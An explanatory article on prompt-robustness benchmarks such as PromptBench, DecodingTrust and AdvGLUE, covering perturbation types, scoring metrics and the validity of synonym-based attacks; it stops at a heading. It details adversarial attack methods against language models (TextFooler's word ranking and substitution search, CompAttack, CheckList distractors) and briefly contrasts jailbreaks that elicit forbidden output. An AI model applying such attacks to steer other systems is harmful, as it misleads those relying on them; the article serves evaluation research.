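# Prompt-robustness benchmarks for large language models: PromptBench, DecodingTrust and what they measure

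## What a prompt-robustness benchmark tests

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a prompt, which is the text a person gives it. The same request can be written with or without typos, in formal or casual English, and neatly laid out or run together on one line. A prompt-robustness benchmark measures how much a model's results change when the form of a request changes but the right answer does not. Researchers run the model on a test with known answers, alter the inputs, run it again and compare the results. They call these deliberate alterations perturbations.

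Most published scores come from clean text in a single format, which is not how people write. Such scores can be too high and can put models in the wrong order. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied small changes to well-known tests and found that typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by about 2%. Among six open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

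### The parts of an input

Suppose the task is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The input starts with an instruction. One instruction used in *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), whose benchmark is also called PromptBench, is "Analyze the tone of this statement and respond with either 'positive' or 'negative'." Demonstrations may follow. These are solved examples, such as "contains no wit, only labored gags" with the answer "negative". The input ends with the sample, which is the sentence to classify, such as "a slow, airless film with nothing to say". The researcher compares the model's output with the expected answer, "negative", which the model is not shown.

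Each part can change while the expected answer stays the same:

| Part altered | Example of a change | What a fall in accuracy points to |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Analyze the tnoe of this statement" | Dependence on how the developer worded the task |
| Demonstrations | Other examples, or one with the wrong label | Dependence on which examples the developer picked, or on their being right |
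| Sample | "a slow, airles film" | Dependence on how the user types |
| Surroundings | Five quotation marks before and after the text | Dependence on stray formatting |

"Robustness to prompts" covers several properties, and a model can have one without another. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded, on six multiple-choice exams. The most harmful padding with stray characters lowered GPT-5's score by an average of 0.77 points and Claude's by 1.87. The most harmful paraphrase of the questions lowered GPT-5's score by 5.66 points but Claude's by only 0.38. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt its results.

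Zhu and colleagues argue that altered instructions matter more than altered samples because one instruction serves many samples, so a bad one can spoil a whole batch of answers rather than just one. A single change to an instruction can do more damage, but a developer writes the instruction once and can test it before release, while samples keep arriving from strangers.

Tests that alter the sample are the older kind. They grew out of adversarial attacks on text classifiers, which were trained for one task and needed no instruction. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, for example, Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo with character and word changes and found that even small changes could lower performance. From 2023, researchers turned to benchmarking instruction-following chat models. Zhu and colleagues adapted seven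 attacks on samples to target instructions. In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on altered samples, unfamiliar styles and misleading demonstrations, each in a separate test.

### Changes that keep the meaning

These tests work only if the perturbations preserve meaning. Romanou and colleagues define a perturbation as meaning-preserving when it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to reach it. Tone and formality may change, and the model may process the two versions differently internally, as long as a person would expect the same answer to both.

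In practice, it is hard to separate alterations that preserve an instruction's meaning from those that change it. Zhu and colleagues showed pairs of original and altered instructions to five human judges. The judges accepted a grammar instruction with "Lool" for "tool" and "deciRe" for "decide", since it was still readable. They rejected a sentiment instruction in which a word-swapping program had replaced "choose" with "pause" in "choose between 'positive' and 'negative'". A model that fails on that instruction has arguably done nothing wrong. The judges also accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer" as a version of "Resolve the following mathematical question", which a stricter panel might not have.

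Typos and spacing errors are less likely than synonym swaps to change a question's meaning. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 2,400 questions altered in the four ways they thought riskiest: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. The judge found five that had lost something essential, for instance because the change broke up the phrase "greater than". Three human annotators labelled a smaller set and agreed with the judge 94% of the time. This is good evidence that those four kinds of change rarely alter a question's meaning, but it does not apply to synonym swaps, which can replace a word with one that means something different.

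A model that answers "positive" to every review is also stable, since no perturbation will change its answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark known as HELM, therefore adds edits that should change the correct answer and checks that the model's answer changes too. It does so only for IMDB film reviews and BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, because each such edit needs a new correct answer and few datasets provide these.

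### Ways to choose the change

The simplest way to alter a prompt is by a fixed rule or at random, for example by putting everything in capitals, dropping the punctuation or replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, expanded three datasets in this way. They also added automatic or handwritten paraphrases and, for the reading questions, placed an unrelated passage next to the relevant one. Tests like these estimate how much ordinary errors and untidy formatting lower a model's performance, which is what most users would like to know. The quality of the estimate depends on how realistic the amount of alteration is. Brittlebench's default setting gives every word a 50% chance of being selected for a typo, and few people make that many. When Romanou and colleagues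 varied the number of typos on two large open-weight models, accuracy fell more or less steadily as typos increased, so the size of the reported drop depends partly on how many typos the researcher chooses to add.

Adversarial search looks for the changes that do the most harm. A program tries many candidates and keeps those that push the model towards a wrong answer. For an attack on the instruction, Zhu and colleagues write the goal as

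$$\max_{\delta \in C} \sum_{(x,y)} L\big[f([P+\delta,\,x]),\,y\big]$$

where P is the instruction, δ the change to it, C the set of allowed changes, x a sample, y its correct answer, f the model and L a measure of how wrong the output is. The sum runs over the whole dataset, so a single δ has to do damage on many samples at once. An attack on a sample drops the sum and alters x instead.

A successful adversarial search proves that a harmful change exists within the allowed limits. Developers need to know this if someone stands to gain by fooling the system, as with a spam filter. The search doesn't show how often users will make that change by accident, and a search that finds nothing may just have been too weak. It also requires many queries. Zhu and colleagues needed about 100 passes through a dataset to build one adversarial instruction, so they did not search against GPT-4 and instead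 reused instructions found on ChatGPT. HELM leaves out adversarial search for the same reason.

Zhu and colleagues say that they use attack programs to simulate the slips of ordinary users. This seems to me the weakest step in their reasoning.

A search may start from the same typos that people make, but it keeps the ones that lower the model's performance, so the average drop it produces will overstate the effect of a typical typo.

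Other tests use uncorrupted text that is natural but probably rare in the model's training data. DecodingTrust includes sentences rewritten in Shakespearean English and questions about events more recent than the training data. Developers can learn from such results that a system tuned on standard English may serve some of its users badly. But it is hard to know what is unfamiliar to a model, since one trained on much of the public web has presumably been trained on a lot of Shakespeare. HELM does not measure this kind of robustness, partly because doing so requires datasets labelled by domain or population and information about the training data that outsiders usually lack.

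A jailbreak also uses odd prompts to produce unwanted output, but it aims for output that the developer has forbidden, such as help with fraud, and succeeds when the model complies. In a robustness test, the request is innocent and the failure is a wrong answer. Guo, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models*, therefore place jailbreaking under "alignment robustness", separate from robustness to prompts and tasks. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists compliance and refusal rates as the measures for jailbreaks, and accuracy drops for altered inputs. A model can improve on one property while getting worse on the other. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 handled a standard set of altered samples better than GPT-3.5 but was easier to jailbreak, possibly because it followed misleading instructions more precisely.

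### The basic scores

Imagine two models that each answer the same ten items, first clean and then altered.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when clean | 8 | 5 |
| Right answers lost after the change | 3 | 1 |
| Right answers gained after the change | 1 | 0 |
| Correct when altered | 6 | 4 |
| Clean accuracy | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robust accuracy | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Absolute drop | 0.2 | 0.1 |
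| Performance drop rate | 25% | 20% |
| Attack success rate | 3 in 8 | 1 in 5 |

Robust accuracy is the share of altered items answered correctly; *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) calls it accuracy under attack. The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. Dividing that drop by clean accuracy gives the performance drop rate, which for model A is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The attack success rate is the share of items a model answered correctly before they were altered but gets wrong afterward.

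Model A has the higher accuracy on altered inputs, and model B has the smaller drop by all three of the other measures. A is the better choice for messy text because it gets more answers right, but B is more robust if robustness means how much of the clean score is kept. A model that does poorly on clean inputs has little room to drop, so the size of a drop means little without the accuracy.

Dividing the drop in score by the clean score is meant to make strong and weak models comparable, and it changes the result in some cases. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) gives the example of one model falling from 80% to 75% and another from 60% to 55%. Both lose 5 points, but the relative drops are 6.25% and 8.33%.

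A net drop in accuracy also hides gains that offset some of the losses. Model A's accuracy fell by two items, but its result changed on four. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses a score that counts changes in both directions, which would be 4 in 10 for A and 1 in 10 for B. Gains are common when prompt changes aren't chosen to lower accuracy. Ackerman and colleagues gave Llama2-chat 13B six versions of a question asking whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. The model answered correctly when the question was in capitals and when it had a capital "Is" and no question mark, but incorrectly in the original and the other three versions.

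When the performance drop rate is computed item by item, it is undefined for any item with a clean score of zero, because the formula divides by that score. Leaving such items out biases the average. The rate also treats falls and rises unequally. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as −700%. Ackerman and colleagues propose using Cohen's h instead, a standard statistic for comparing two proportions. It is calculated by taking twice the arcsine of the square root of each score and finding the difference. Dividing by π puts the result between −1 and 1, and the same fall and rise become −0.5 and 0.5. For Llama3-Instruct 70B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the average change on this scale was only −0.04 because rises and falls largely cancelled out, but the average size of the change regardless of direction was 0.15.

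### Several wordings at once

With more than two versions of each item, researchers can report the spread between the best and worst wording, or the worst result alone. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) treats the worst result as a lower bound on what a user might get. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the worst result was 9.38%, 45.48 percentage points below the best.

Worst-case accuracy can mean either accuracy on the worst version of the prompts or, as HELM scores it, the share of items a model gets right in every version. If a model answers ten items in two versions and misses items 1 and 2 in one and items 3 and 4 in the other, the first measure gives 80% and the second 60%. The second can fall but not rise as a benchmark adds versions, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many were tried.

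Consistency measures how often a model gives the same answer to an item in every configuration, whether or not the answer is correct. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) ran nine open-weight models on 100 items from each of six datasets. They used 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrases, two numbers of demonstrations, three levels of stray characters and two settings for output randomness. On IMDB reviews, every model scored between 95% and 97%, but gave the same answer in all 24 configurations on 81% to 94% of items. If errors were independent across configurations, that figure would have been 33% to 54%, so the mistakes cluster on the same few reviews.

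Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness comes with mastery of a task and may need less separate measurement. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency across their models and datasets. In the same study, however, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy on BoolQ but had consistency of 78% and 56%, a difference that someone comparing only their accuracy would have missed. The study also left out closed models and adversarial search.

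Comparing figures across studies is even riskier, because research groups have mostly written their own code for perturbations that share a name. If "typos" cause a 5-point drop in one study and a 10-point drop in another, the difference may only reflect how many letters each program changed. *perturber* (2026) offers a shared catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families to deal with this.

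## AdvGLUE: how altered test sentences are made and checked

Researchers can make perturbations comparable by sharing code or by publishing the altered items so that every model gets the same ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) took the second approach in *Adversarial GLUE*, which introduced a fixed test called AdvGLUE. They applied 14 attacks, most of them developed by other groups, to a standard set of language tasks called GLUE, and had people check much of the output. DecodingTrust later reused AdvGLUE's items, and PromptBench used several of the same attacks.

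AdvGLUE covers five of the GLUE tasks:

- SST-2: is a sentence from a film review positive or negative?
- QQP: do two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing?
- QNLI: does a sentence contain the answer to a question?
- RTE: does one sentence follow from another?
- MNLI: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither?

AdvGLUE alters only samples, since the classifiers of 2021 took no instruction.

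### How a word-level attack works

About half of AdvGLUE consists of sentences in which a program changed a few words after searching for changes that make a surrogate model fail. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, set out the usual method in an attack called TextFooler. The program cannot see inside the model. It can only submit text and read off the model's answer and confidence scores. It then works as follows:

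1. Rank the words. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. Ignore stop words such as "the".
2. Propose replacements for the most important word. Each word in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that words of similar meaning lie close together. Take up to 50 of the nearest words, require a similarity of at least 0.7, and drop any that are a different part of speech.
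3. Check the sentence. Insert each candidate, compare the new sentence with the old one using a second model that turns whole sentences into numbers, and drop candidates that fall below a similarity limit.
4. Test what remains. If any candidate changes the model's answer, keep the one that leaves the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and return to step 2 with the next word.

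The importance of a word w in a sentence X is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

where F_Y is the model's score for the correct answer Y, and the second term is that score with w deleted. If deleting w is enough to change the answer, the program also adds the rise in the score of the new answer.

One negative review in the paper reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Suppose the model scores it 0.90 negative and 0.10 positive. Removing "totally" lowers the negative score to 0.80, so that word's importance is 0.10. Removing "contrived" changes the scores to 0.40 negative and 0.60 positive. Because this flips the answer, the word's importance is the fall in the negative score plus the rise in the positive score, (0.90 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.10) = 1.00. The program therefore starts with "contrived". The swaps below are the published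 ones, but the scores and the order are invented to show the procedure.

| Step | Negative score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.90 | Negative |
| "contrived" becomes "engineered" | 0.70 | Negative |
| "situations" becomes "circumstances" | 0.55 | Negative |
| "totally" becomes "fully" | 0.45 | Positive |

The program stops at that point. A person would still call the review negative, so the altered sentence is a valid adversarial example. The edit is also heavy, changing three of twelve words.

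The ranking accounts for much of the attack's effect. Jin and colleagues' attack reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, but accuracy fell only to 68.3% when they changed the same share of words and picked them at random.

### Where the replacement words come from

The five word-level attacks in AdvGLUE differ mainly in step 2. TextFooler looks for replacement words whose embeddings are close to that of the original word. For sentiment items, Wang and colleagues raised its similarity threshold to 0.8. In one AdvGLUE item, TextFooler replaces "chest" with "torso".

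*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) can misspell a key word, turning "foolish" into "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh" or "fo0lish", or replace it with a near neighbour such as "silly". It tries each kind of edit and keeps whichever lowers the model's confidence most. Many classifiers of the time had a fixed dictionary and treated every unlisted word as the same "unknown" symbol, so misspelling a key word amounted to deleting it, though readers hardly noticed. AdvGLUE uses only the spelling edits.

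BERT-Attack generates candidates with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, rank words by masking them one at a time, but leave the word visible when they use BERT to generate replacements, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could also predict "dog". Unlike embeddings, this method takes account of the surrounding words, but a word that fits the context may not mean the same as the original. BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the program removes antonyms with a dictionary. One resulting AdvGLUE item describes a film idea as "far smaller funny than the original", where the reviewer wrote "less funny".

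SememePSO uses a different source of replacement words and a different search. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, take the words from HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. One word may replace another if they share a part of speech and a sense with the same sememes. The program keeps 60 altered versions of the whole sentence rather than ranking individual words. Each version starts with one random swap and is scored by the probability the model gives to a wrong answer. In each round, the program moves every version towards its own best form so far and the best form found by any version, then adds a few random swaps. It stops when one version changes the model's answer. Because it works on whole sentences, it can find combinations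 of swaps that a word-by-word search would miss.

The combined attack, CompAttack, is the only one of the five that needs access to the surrogate's internals as AdvGLUE uses them. It looks for a small shift in the numbers that represent the words, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(e^*) = \lVert e^* \rVert_p + c \cdot g(x')$$

Here e* is the shift, the first term is its size, g measures how far the altered text x′ is from causing the desired error, and c sets the balance between the two. The result must stay close to a typo, a dictionary synonym or a word that BERT would use in that context. In one item, "bubble" became "bybble".

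### Whole-sentence changes and human-written items

Three attacks rewrite the whole sentence. SCPN is a paraphrasing model that rewrites it using one of ten common grammatical structures. T3 represents the sentence as a tree, adjusts the numbers at its root and turns the result back into text, repeating this until the surrogate answers wrongly. AdvFever applies 23 handwritten rules, which produced stilted sentences and changed the surrogates' answers on only 0.3% to 6.6% of items, depending on the task, compared with 48% to 98% for T3.

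Two more attacks add distracting text and need no search. CheckList adds random links and usernames. StressTest appends "and true is true" (once or five times) or "and false is not true" to the second sentence of a pair. One RTE item ends "Bacteria is winning the war against antibiotics and true is true", and the surrogate models no longer classified it as following from the first sentence. Adding a statement that is always true cannot affect whether the second sentence follows from the first, so these items are more certain to keep their original answer than any item altered by a synonym swap.

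The remaining four sources supply items that people wrote or that a program generated from handwritten templates. CheckList also supplies reviews such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." StressTest supplies arithmetic reasoning items. AdvSQuAD supplies distracting sentences, such as one giving the date of the "Champ Bowl" next to a question about the Super Bowl. For ANLI, people wrote sentence pairs to make a model fail, researchers retrained the model on those pairs, and people then wrote harder ones.

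Most of these are difficult questions rather than altered ones. An ANLI item has no unaltered version, so a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model is sensitive to wording. Models did worst on this part of AdvGLUE. DeBERTa, which had the best average, got 75% of the typo items right and 23% of the ANLI items.

### From raw attacks to 4,978 test items

Wang and colleagues started from GLUE's development sets, which are public items with known answers. They sampled 1,000 cases for each of the three larger tasks and used all the items for SST-2 and RTE. They ran the attacks against three surrogates: BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT with a longer and better-tuned training run) and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Word-level items then had to pass these filters:

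- Transfer: an item made against one surrogate also had to defeat the other two.
- Word limit: the attack could change no more than 15% of the words. The film review above would have failed. In a sentence of six words or fewer, even one change is too many.
- Agreement: at least four of five crowd workers had to choose the same answer.
- Same answer: the workers' choice had to match the original answer.

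Paraphrased sentences went through the same process, except that a similarity score replaced the word limit. The workers first practised on 20 clean items and had to get at least 85% right. Of the 100 people who tried each task, between 33 and 70 qualified.

| Kind of item | Number in the test set | Checked by AdvGLUE's annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Changed words | 2,546 | Yes |
| Rewritten sentences | 672 | Yes |
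| Added distractions | 1,013 | No |
| Human-written | 747 | No |

Wang and colleagues did not put the last two groups through the check because they considered both valid by definition or by earlier annotation. They keep the answers to the 4,978 test items hidden and have released another 738 items to the public.

Annotators agreed with one another much more on the filtered items than on the raw ones, and a randomly chosen annotator matched the majority on 85% to 92% of the filtered items, depending on the task. Neither result is independent evidence of quality, because the filter removed items on which people disagreed. Requiring four of five votes to agree already guarantees a match rate of about 80%.

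### What the 90% figure counts

Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that around 90% of machine-made adversarial examples either change the original sentence's meaning or mislead people too. This is AdvGLUE's best-known finding, but their breakdown supports a weaker claim, because the 90% includes examples removed by any filter.

On SST-2, out of every 100 successful word-level attacks, about 62 failed to transfer to other models and another 16 changed too many words. Human annotators reviewed the remaining 22. They accepted 10, could not agree on 8, and agreed on a label different from the original for 4. Across the five tasks, the two automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of items before human review. The transfer filter can remove sentences that fool BERT but not RoBERTa, even if they are good English and keep their original meaning.

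Of the items that people did read, they rejected between 53% and 71%, depending on the task. That is still most of them, and the rate varies a great deal between attacks:

| Attack | Rejected by annotators, SST-2 | Rejected by annotators, MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 22% | 35% |
| CompAttack | 50% | 83% |
| BERT-Attack | 52% | 80% |
| TextFooler | 63% | 78% |
| SememePSO | 65% | 77% |

The percentages are based only on items that passed both automatic filters. The results are far better for typos than for word swaps, which fits Romanou and colleagues' later finding that spelling and spacing errors rarely change a question's meaning.

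An invalid item lowers a model's score even when the model is right. Jin and colleagues give an example from their own attack, TextFooler. The sentence "a kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running". TextFooler changes "a kid is running" to "a girl is running", which no longer follows because the kid may be a boy. A model that correctly changes its answer is then marked wrong. If 40 of 100 items are invalid in this way, a model that answers all 100 correctly scores 60%.

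The search makes the problem worse, because a good model is most likely to change its answer when the meaning of the sentence has changed. So even if bad candidates are a minority at step 2, they can be a majority of those that change the model's answer.

### Are synonym attacks valid?

Before AdvGLUE appeared, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.28, below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. In one case, TextFooler had turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the model correctly changed its answer from positive to negative. When the researchers tightened the similarity limits to match human judgement and added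 a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Some of the remaining successful attacks revealed real failures, such as a review on which BERT changed its answer when "film" became "films".

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, went further and estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks by four methods, TextFooler and BERT-Attack among them, do not preserve meaning. They did not have people judge whole sentences. They collected ratings of single swaps and calculated

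$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

where p(i) is the chance that an attack changes i words and q is the share of single swaps that people accept. For TextFooler, q was 24% when raters saw the surrounding words. Two swaps are then both acceptable about 6% of the time, and three about 1%. The formula treats swaps as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate generous, since people probably object more as changes pile up. But if bad swaps cluster in certain sentences, more of the other sentences are sound than the formula implies.

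The same study has a firmer result that doesn't rely on this assumption. When Hauser and colleagues required each new word to have an embedding similarity of at least 0.5 to the word it replaced, BERT-Attack's success rate on news articles fell from 79% to 21%. Most of its successes had depended on replacements that didn't meet even this loose threshold.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the problem to the lists of candidate words. A list of 30 words from TextFooler's embeddings contained on average only 0.22 synonyms that fitted the sense of the original word. BERT's lists contained 0.14 when the word was visible and 0.08 when it was hidden. They used WordNet, a dictionary of word senses, to identify synonyms. It leaves out some acceptable substitutes, so the true numbers are probably higher. The sentence check in step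 3 does not solve the problem. Replacing words with their antonyms left the similarity score about as high as replacing them with synonyms, because the sentence encoder responds mostly to how many words two sentences share.

People also find it hard to mislead a sentiment model without changing the sentiment of the text. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers tried to mislead a model by replacing words. Other people judged that only 58% of the attempts that misled the model kept the original sentiment.

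These criticisms apply less strongly to AdvGLUE than to the raw attacks. Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues both describe TextFooler as using a minimum word similarity of 0.5, which is looser than AdvGLUE's 0.7 or 0.8. They also asked whether the altered sentences kept their meaning, but a benchmark only requires that the correct answer stay the same. "Far smaller funny" is a poor paraphrase of "far less funny", but the review is still negative. Jin and colleagues had people label original and attacked film reviews, and the labels agreed 92% of the time. That figure and the 96% to 99% can both be roughly right, since they measure different things.

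Voting did not catch everything, and two of the QQP examples that Wang and colleagues print are doubtful. In one, SememePSO changed "influenced your life" to "infected your life", but the expected answer is still that the question is equivalent to one about influence. In the other, the original questions asked about learning martial arts at 26 and at 24, so the answer was "not equivalent". The paraphrasing model changed 26 to 24, which made the questions match, but AdvGLUE still counts the surrogates' answer of "equivalent" as a mistake.

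### What the transfer filter does to the scores

Wang and colleagues tested ten models, four of which had extra training for robustness. All ten scored far lower on AdvGLUE than on GLUE. ELECTRA, which had the highest GLUE average, fell from 93.16 to 41.69.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 |
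| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 |

ELECTRA's average scores on GLUE and AdvGLUE come from different items, so the drop between them doesn't show how much altered wording harms a good model. GLUE uses ordinary sentences. AdvGLUE uses human-written puzzles and distractions, plus altered sentences that Wang and colleagues kept because three models related to ELECTRA had failed on them. Attacks that those models withstood were left out. ELECTRA scored 23% on AdvGLUE's RTE task, where guessing would give about 50%. A score that far below chance suggests that the selection of items contributed a lot to the drop.

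The transfer filter kept only items that all three surrogate models got wrong. Wang and colleagues then trained new copies of BERT and RoBERTa from different random starting points. The new RoBERTa got between 50% and 60% of the word-level items right, depending on the attack. Many of the original failures were therefore specific to one training run, not common to RoBERTa in general, even though the filter was meant to keep only shared weaknesses.

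The filter biases the surviving items in other ways too. It keeps sentences that are hard for BERT and its close relatives, so the test misses weaknesses that these surrogates don't have, and a model can do well by making different mistakes. It also lets invalid items through more easily than valid ones, because when an edit changes a sentence's correct answer, every competent model gives the new answer and is marked wrong. The human vote then has to remove these items.

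Wang and colleagues acknowledge the concern about different mistakes and reply that ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate, did worse than RoBERTa, which was. This shows that the items are hard for more than the surrogates, but not that the ranking is fair. The other three non-surrogates all beat both surrogates, and T5 beat RoBERTa despite a lower GLUE score. Either T5 is more robust or it is merely less like RoBERTa, and AdvGLUE scores don't show which.

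### Use since 2021

Researchers still run AdvGLUE on models far larger than those it was built for. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) lists it among the first systematic tests of adversarial robustness. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on a platform that includes 576 AdvGLUE items. Since the main test set is hidden, these items presumably come from the 738 public ones, which had been online for years and may have been in the models' training data. The platform adds an instruction to each item, such as "The answer should be exactly 'yes' or 'no'", and reports only robust accuracy.

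Without clean accuracy, that number mixes robustness with ability at the task. Deniz and colleagues report, for example, that one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models struggled with MNLI items. But MNLI is difficult even on clean items, where the annotators who qualified to check AdvGLUE matched the official answers only 80% of the time when working alone.

*Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses the absolute drop in accuracy on SST-2, QQP and MNLI to measure how compressing a language model affects its robustness. Its altered items come from AdvGLUE++, a successor to AdvGLUE that DecodingTrust built by running the word-level attacks against newer surrogate models.

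## PromptBench: changing the instruction instead of the question

AdvGLUE and its successor change the sample. In June 2023, Zhu and colleagues instead kept the samples unchanged and applied several of the same attacks to the instruction, to find out how much changing a few of its words could damage a whole set of answers.

The benchmark's original name was PromptBench, which some later papers still use. The July 2024 version of its paper is titled *PromptRobust*. PromptBench is now the name of a software library that some of the benchmark's creators released in December 2023, and the library includes the benchmark's attacks. From here on, PromptRobust means the benchmark and PromptBench means the library.

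*PromptBench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the library as general code for evaluating language models. Besides running the attacks, the library loads models and datasets, builds prompts and analyses results. It also includes DyVal, which generates new test items at a chosen level of complexity that a model is unlikely to have seen in training. The developers added support for GPT-4o in May 2024. In August 2024 they added a second version of DyVal and PromptEval, a way to evaluate a model on many wordings with less computation. These are the latest entries in the copy of the project's news list on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

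Zhu, Zhao and colleagues promised continuous support for PromptBench, but that support has ended. The code was last updated on 20 February 2026 and is now in Microsoft Archive, a collection of read-only projects. Anyone can still copy and adapt the code. Users can also run the attacks in other software, such as OpenCompass, a separate evaluation toolkit. Its *Prompt Attack* guide explains how, though users have to download PromptBench first.

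### The instructions, tasks and models

PromptRobust has four types of prompt. A task-oriented instruction states the task, as in "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text". A role-oriented instruction gives the model a role, as in "In the role of a sentiment analysis tool". Each can come with three examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot).

The 13 datasets are:

- Eight from GLUE. Five are the ones AdvGLUE uses. The others are CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?), MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) and WNLI (does one sentence follow from another, given what a pronoun refers to?).
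- MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects.
- SQuAD V2, which has questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable.
- IWSLT 2017 and UN Multi, which test translation of talks and of United Nations documents.
- Math, a set of problems that runs from algebra to calculus.

Zhu and colleagues score most tasks by accuracy, but they score reading comprehension and translation by how closely the output matches a reference answer. Because the scales differ, they report the performance drop rate. A rate of 0.33 means that a model lost a third of the score it got with the original prompt.

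PromptBench used only part of each dataset to save computing time. Most models answered up to 1,000 items from each GLUE dataset, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered only 200. The tests also included 10 items for each MMLU subject and 160 maths problems.

Zhu and colleagues first tested nine models with clean instructions. Three could barely do the tasks (Dolly, for example, scored 0.53% on QQP), so the researchers attacked only the other six: Google's instruction-tuned Flan-T5-large and Flan-UL2, Vicuna-13B, Llama2-13B-chat, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

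For each type of prompt they attacked the three instructions that scored best when clean. That makes 12 instructions per dataset, and seven attacks turn them into 84 altered ones. They ran the search on five models, because GPT-4 reused the instructions found on ChatGPT. The total should therefore be

$$3 \times 4 \times 5 \times 13 \times 7 = 5{,}460$$

Vicuna and Llama 2 gave meaningless output on four of the datasets (SQuAD V2, Math and the two translation sets), so Zhu and colleagues skipped those. This removes 4 × 84 = 336 instructions for each model, or 672 in all, and leaves the 4,788 that they report. Their footnote subtracts 336 × 3 × 2, but the 3 is a misprint, since including it would leave only 3,444.

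### Seven attacks at four levels

Each attack searches for the change to the instruction that causes the most errors across a whole dataset. The search therefore favours changes that disrupt the task itself over those that affect only a few unusual samples.

Zhu and colleagues give one example of each attack, using an instruction that begins "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem".

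| Level | Attack | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | "instructorr" for "instructor", "answers" for "answer" |
| Character | DeepWordBug | "iestructor" for "instructor", "answex" for "answer" |
| Word | TextFooler | "prof" for "instructor", "address" for "answer" |
| Word | BERT-Attack | "sum" for "answer" |
| Sentence | CheckList | "KjPJJ2a7RB" added at the end |
| Sentence | StressTest | "and false is not true" added at the end |
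| Semantic | Translation | The whole instruction becomes "Compute the result of" |

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger choose their edits much as they do in AdvGLUE. DeepWordBug, another program that adds typos, may make up to 30 single-character edits to an instruction. TextFooler requires a similarity of at least 0.6 between the old word and the new one, compared with 0.7 or 0.8 in AdvGLUE, though the whole instruction must also stay close to the original. Replacing "answer" with "address" met both requirements.

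The sentence-level attacks have few options. CheckList uses 50 random ten-character strings of letters and digits, and StressTest uses the same three additions as AdvGLUE.

The semantic level is new. For each English instruction, GPT-4 wrote ten versions in each of six languages (Chinese, French, Arabic, Spanish, Japanese and Korean), and Google Translate put them back into English, giving 60 rewordings, some with the slightly odd phrasing of machine translation. Of the four levels, this one is closest to ordinary use, since many people write to chatbots through a translator.

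All seven attacks leave the samples unchanged, so none of them tests what happens when someone misspells a drug name or swaps one specialist term for another.

### What the attacks did

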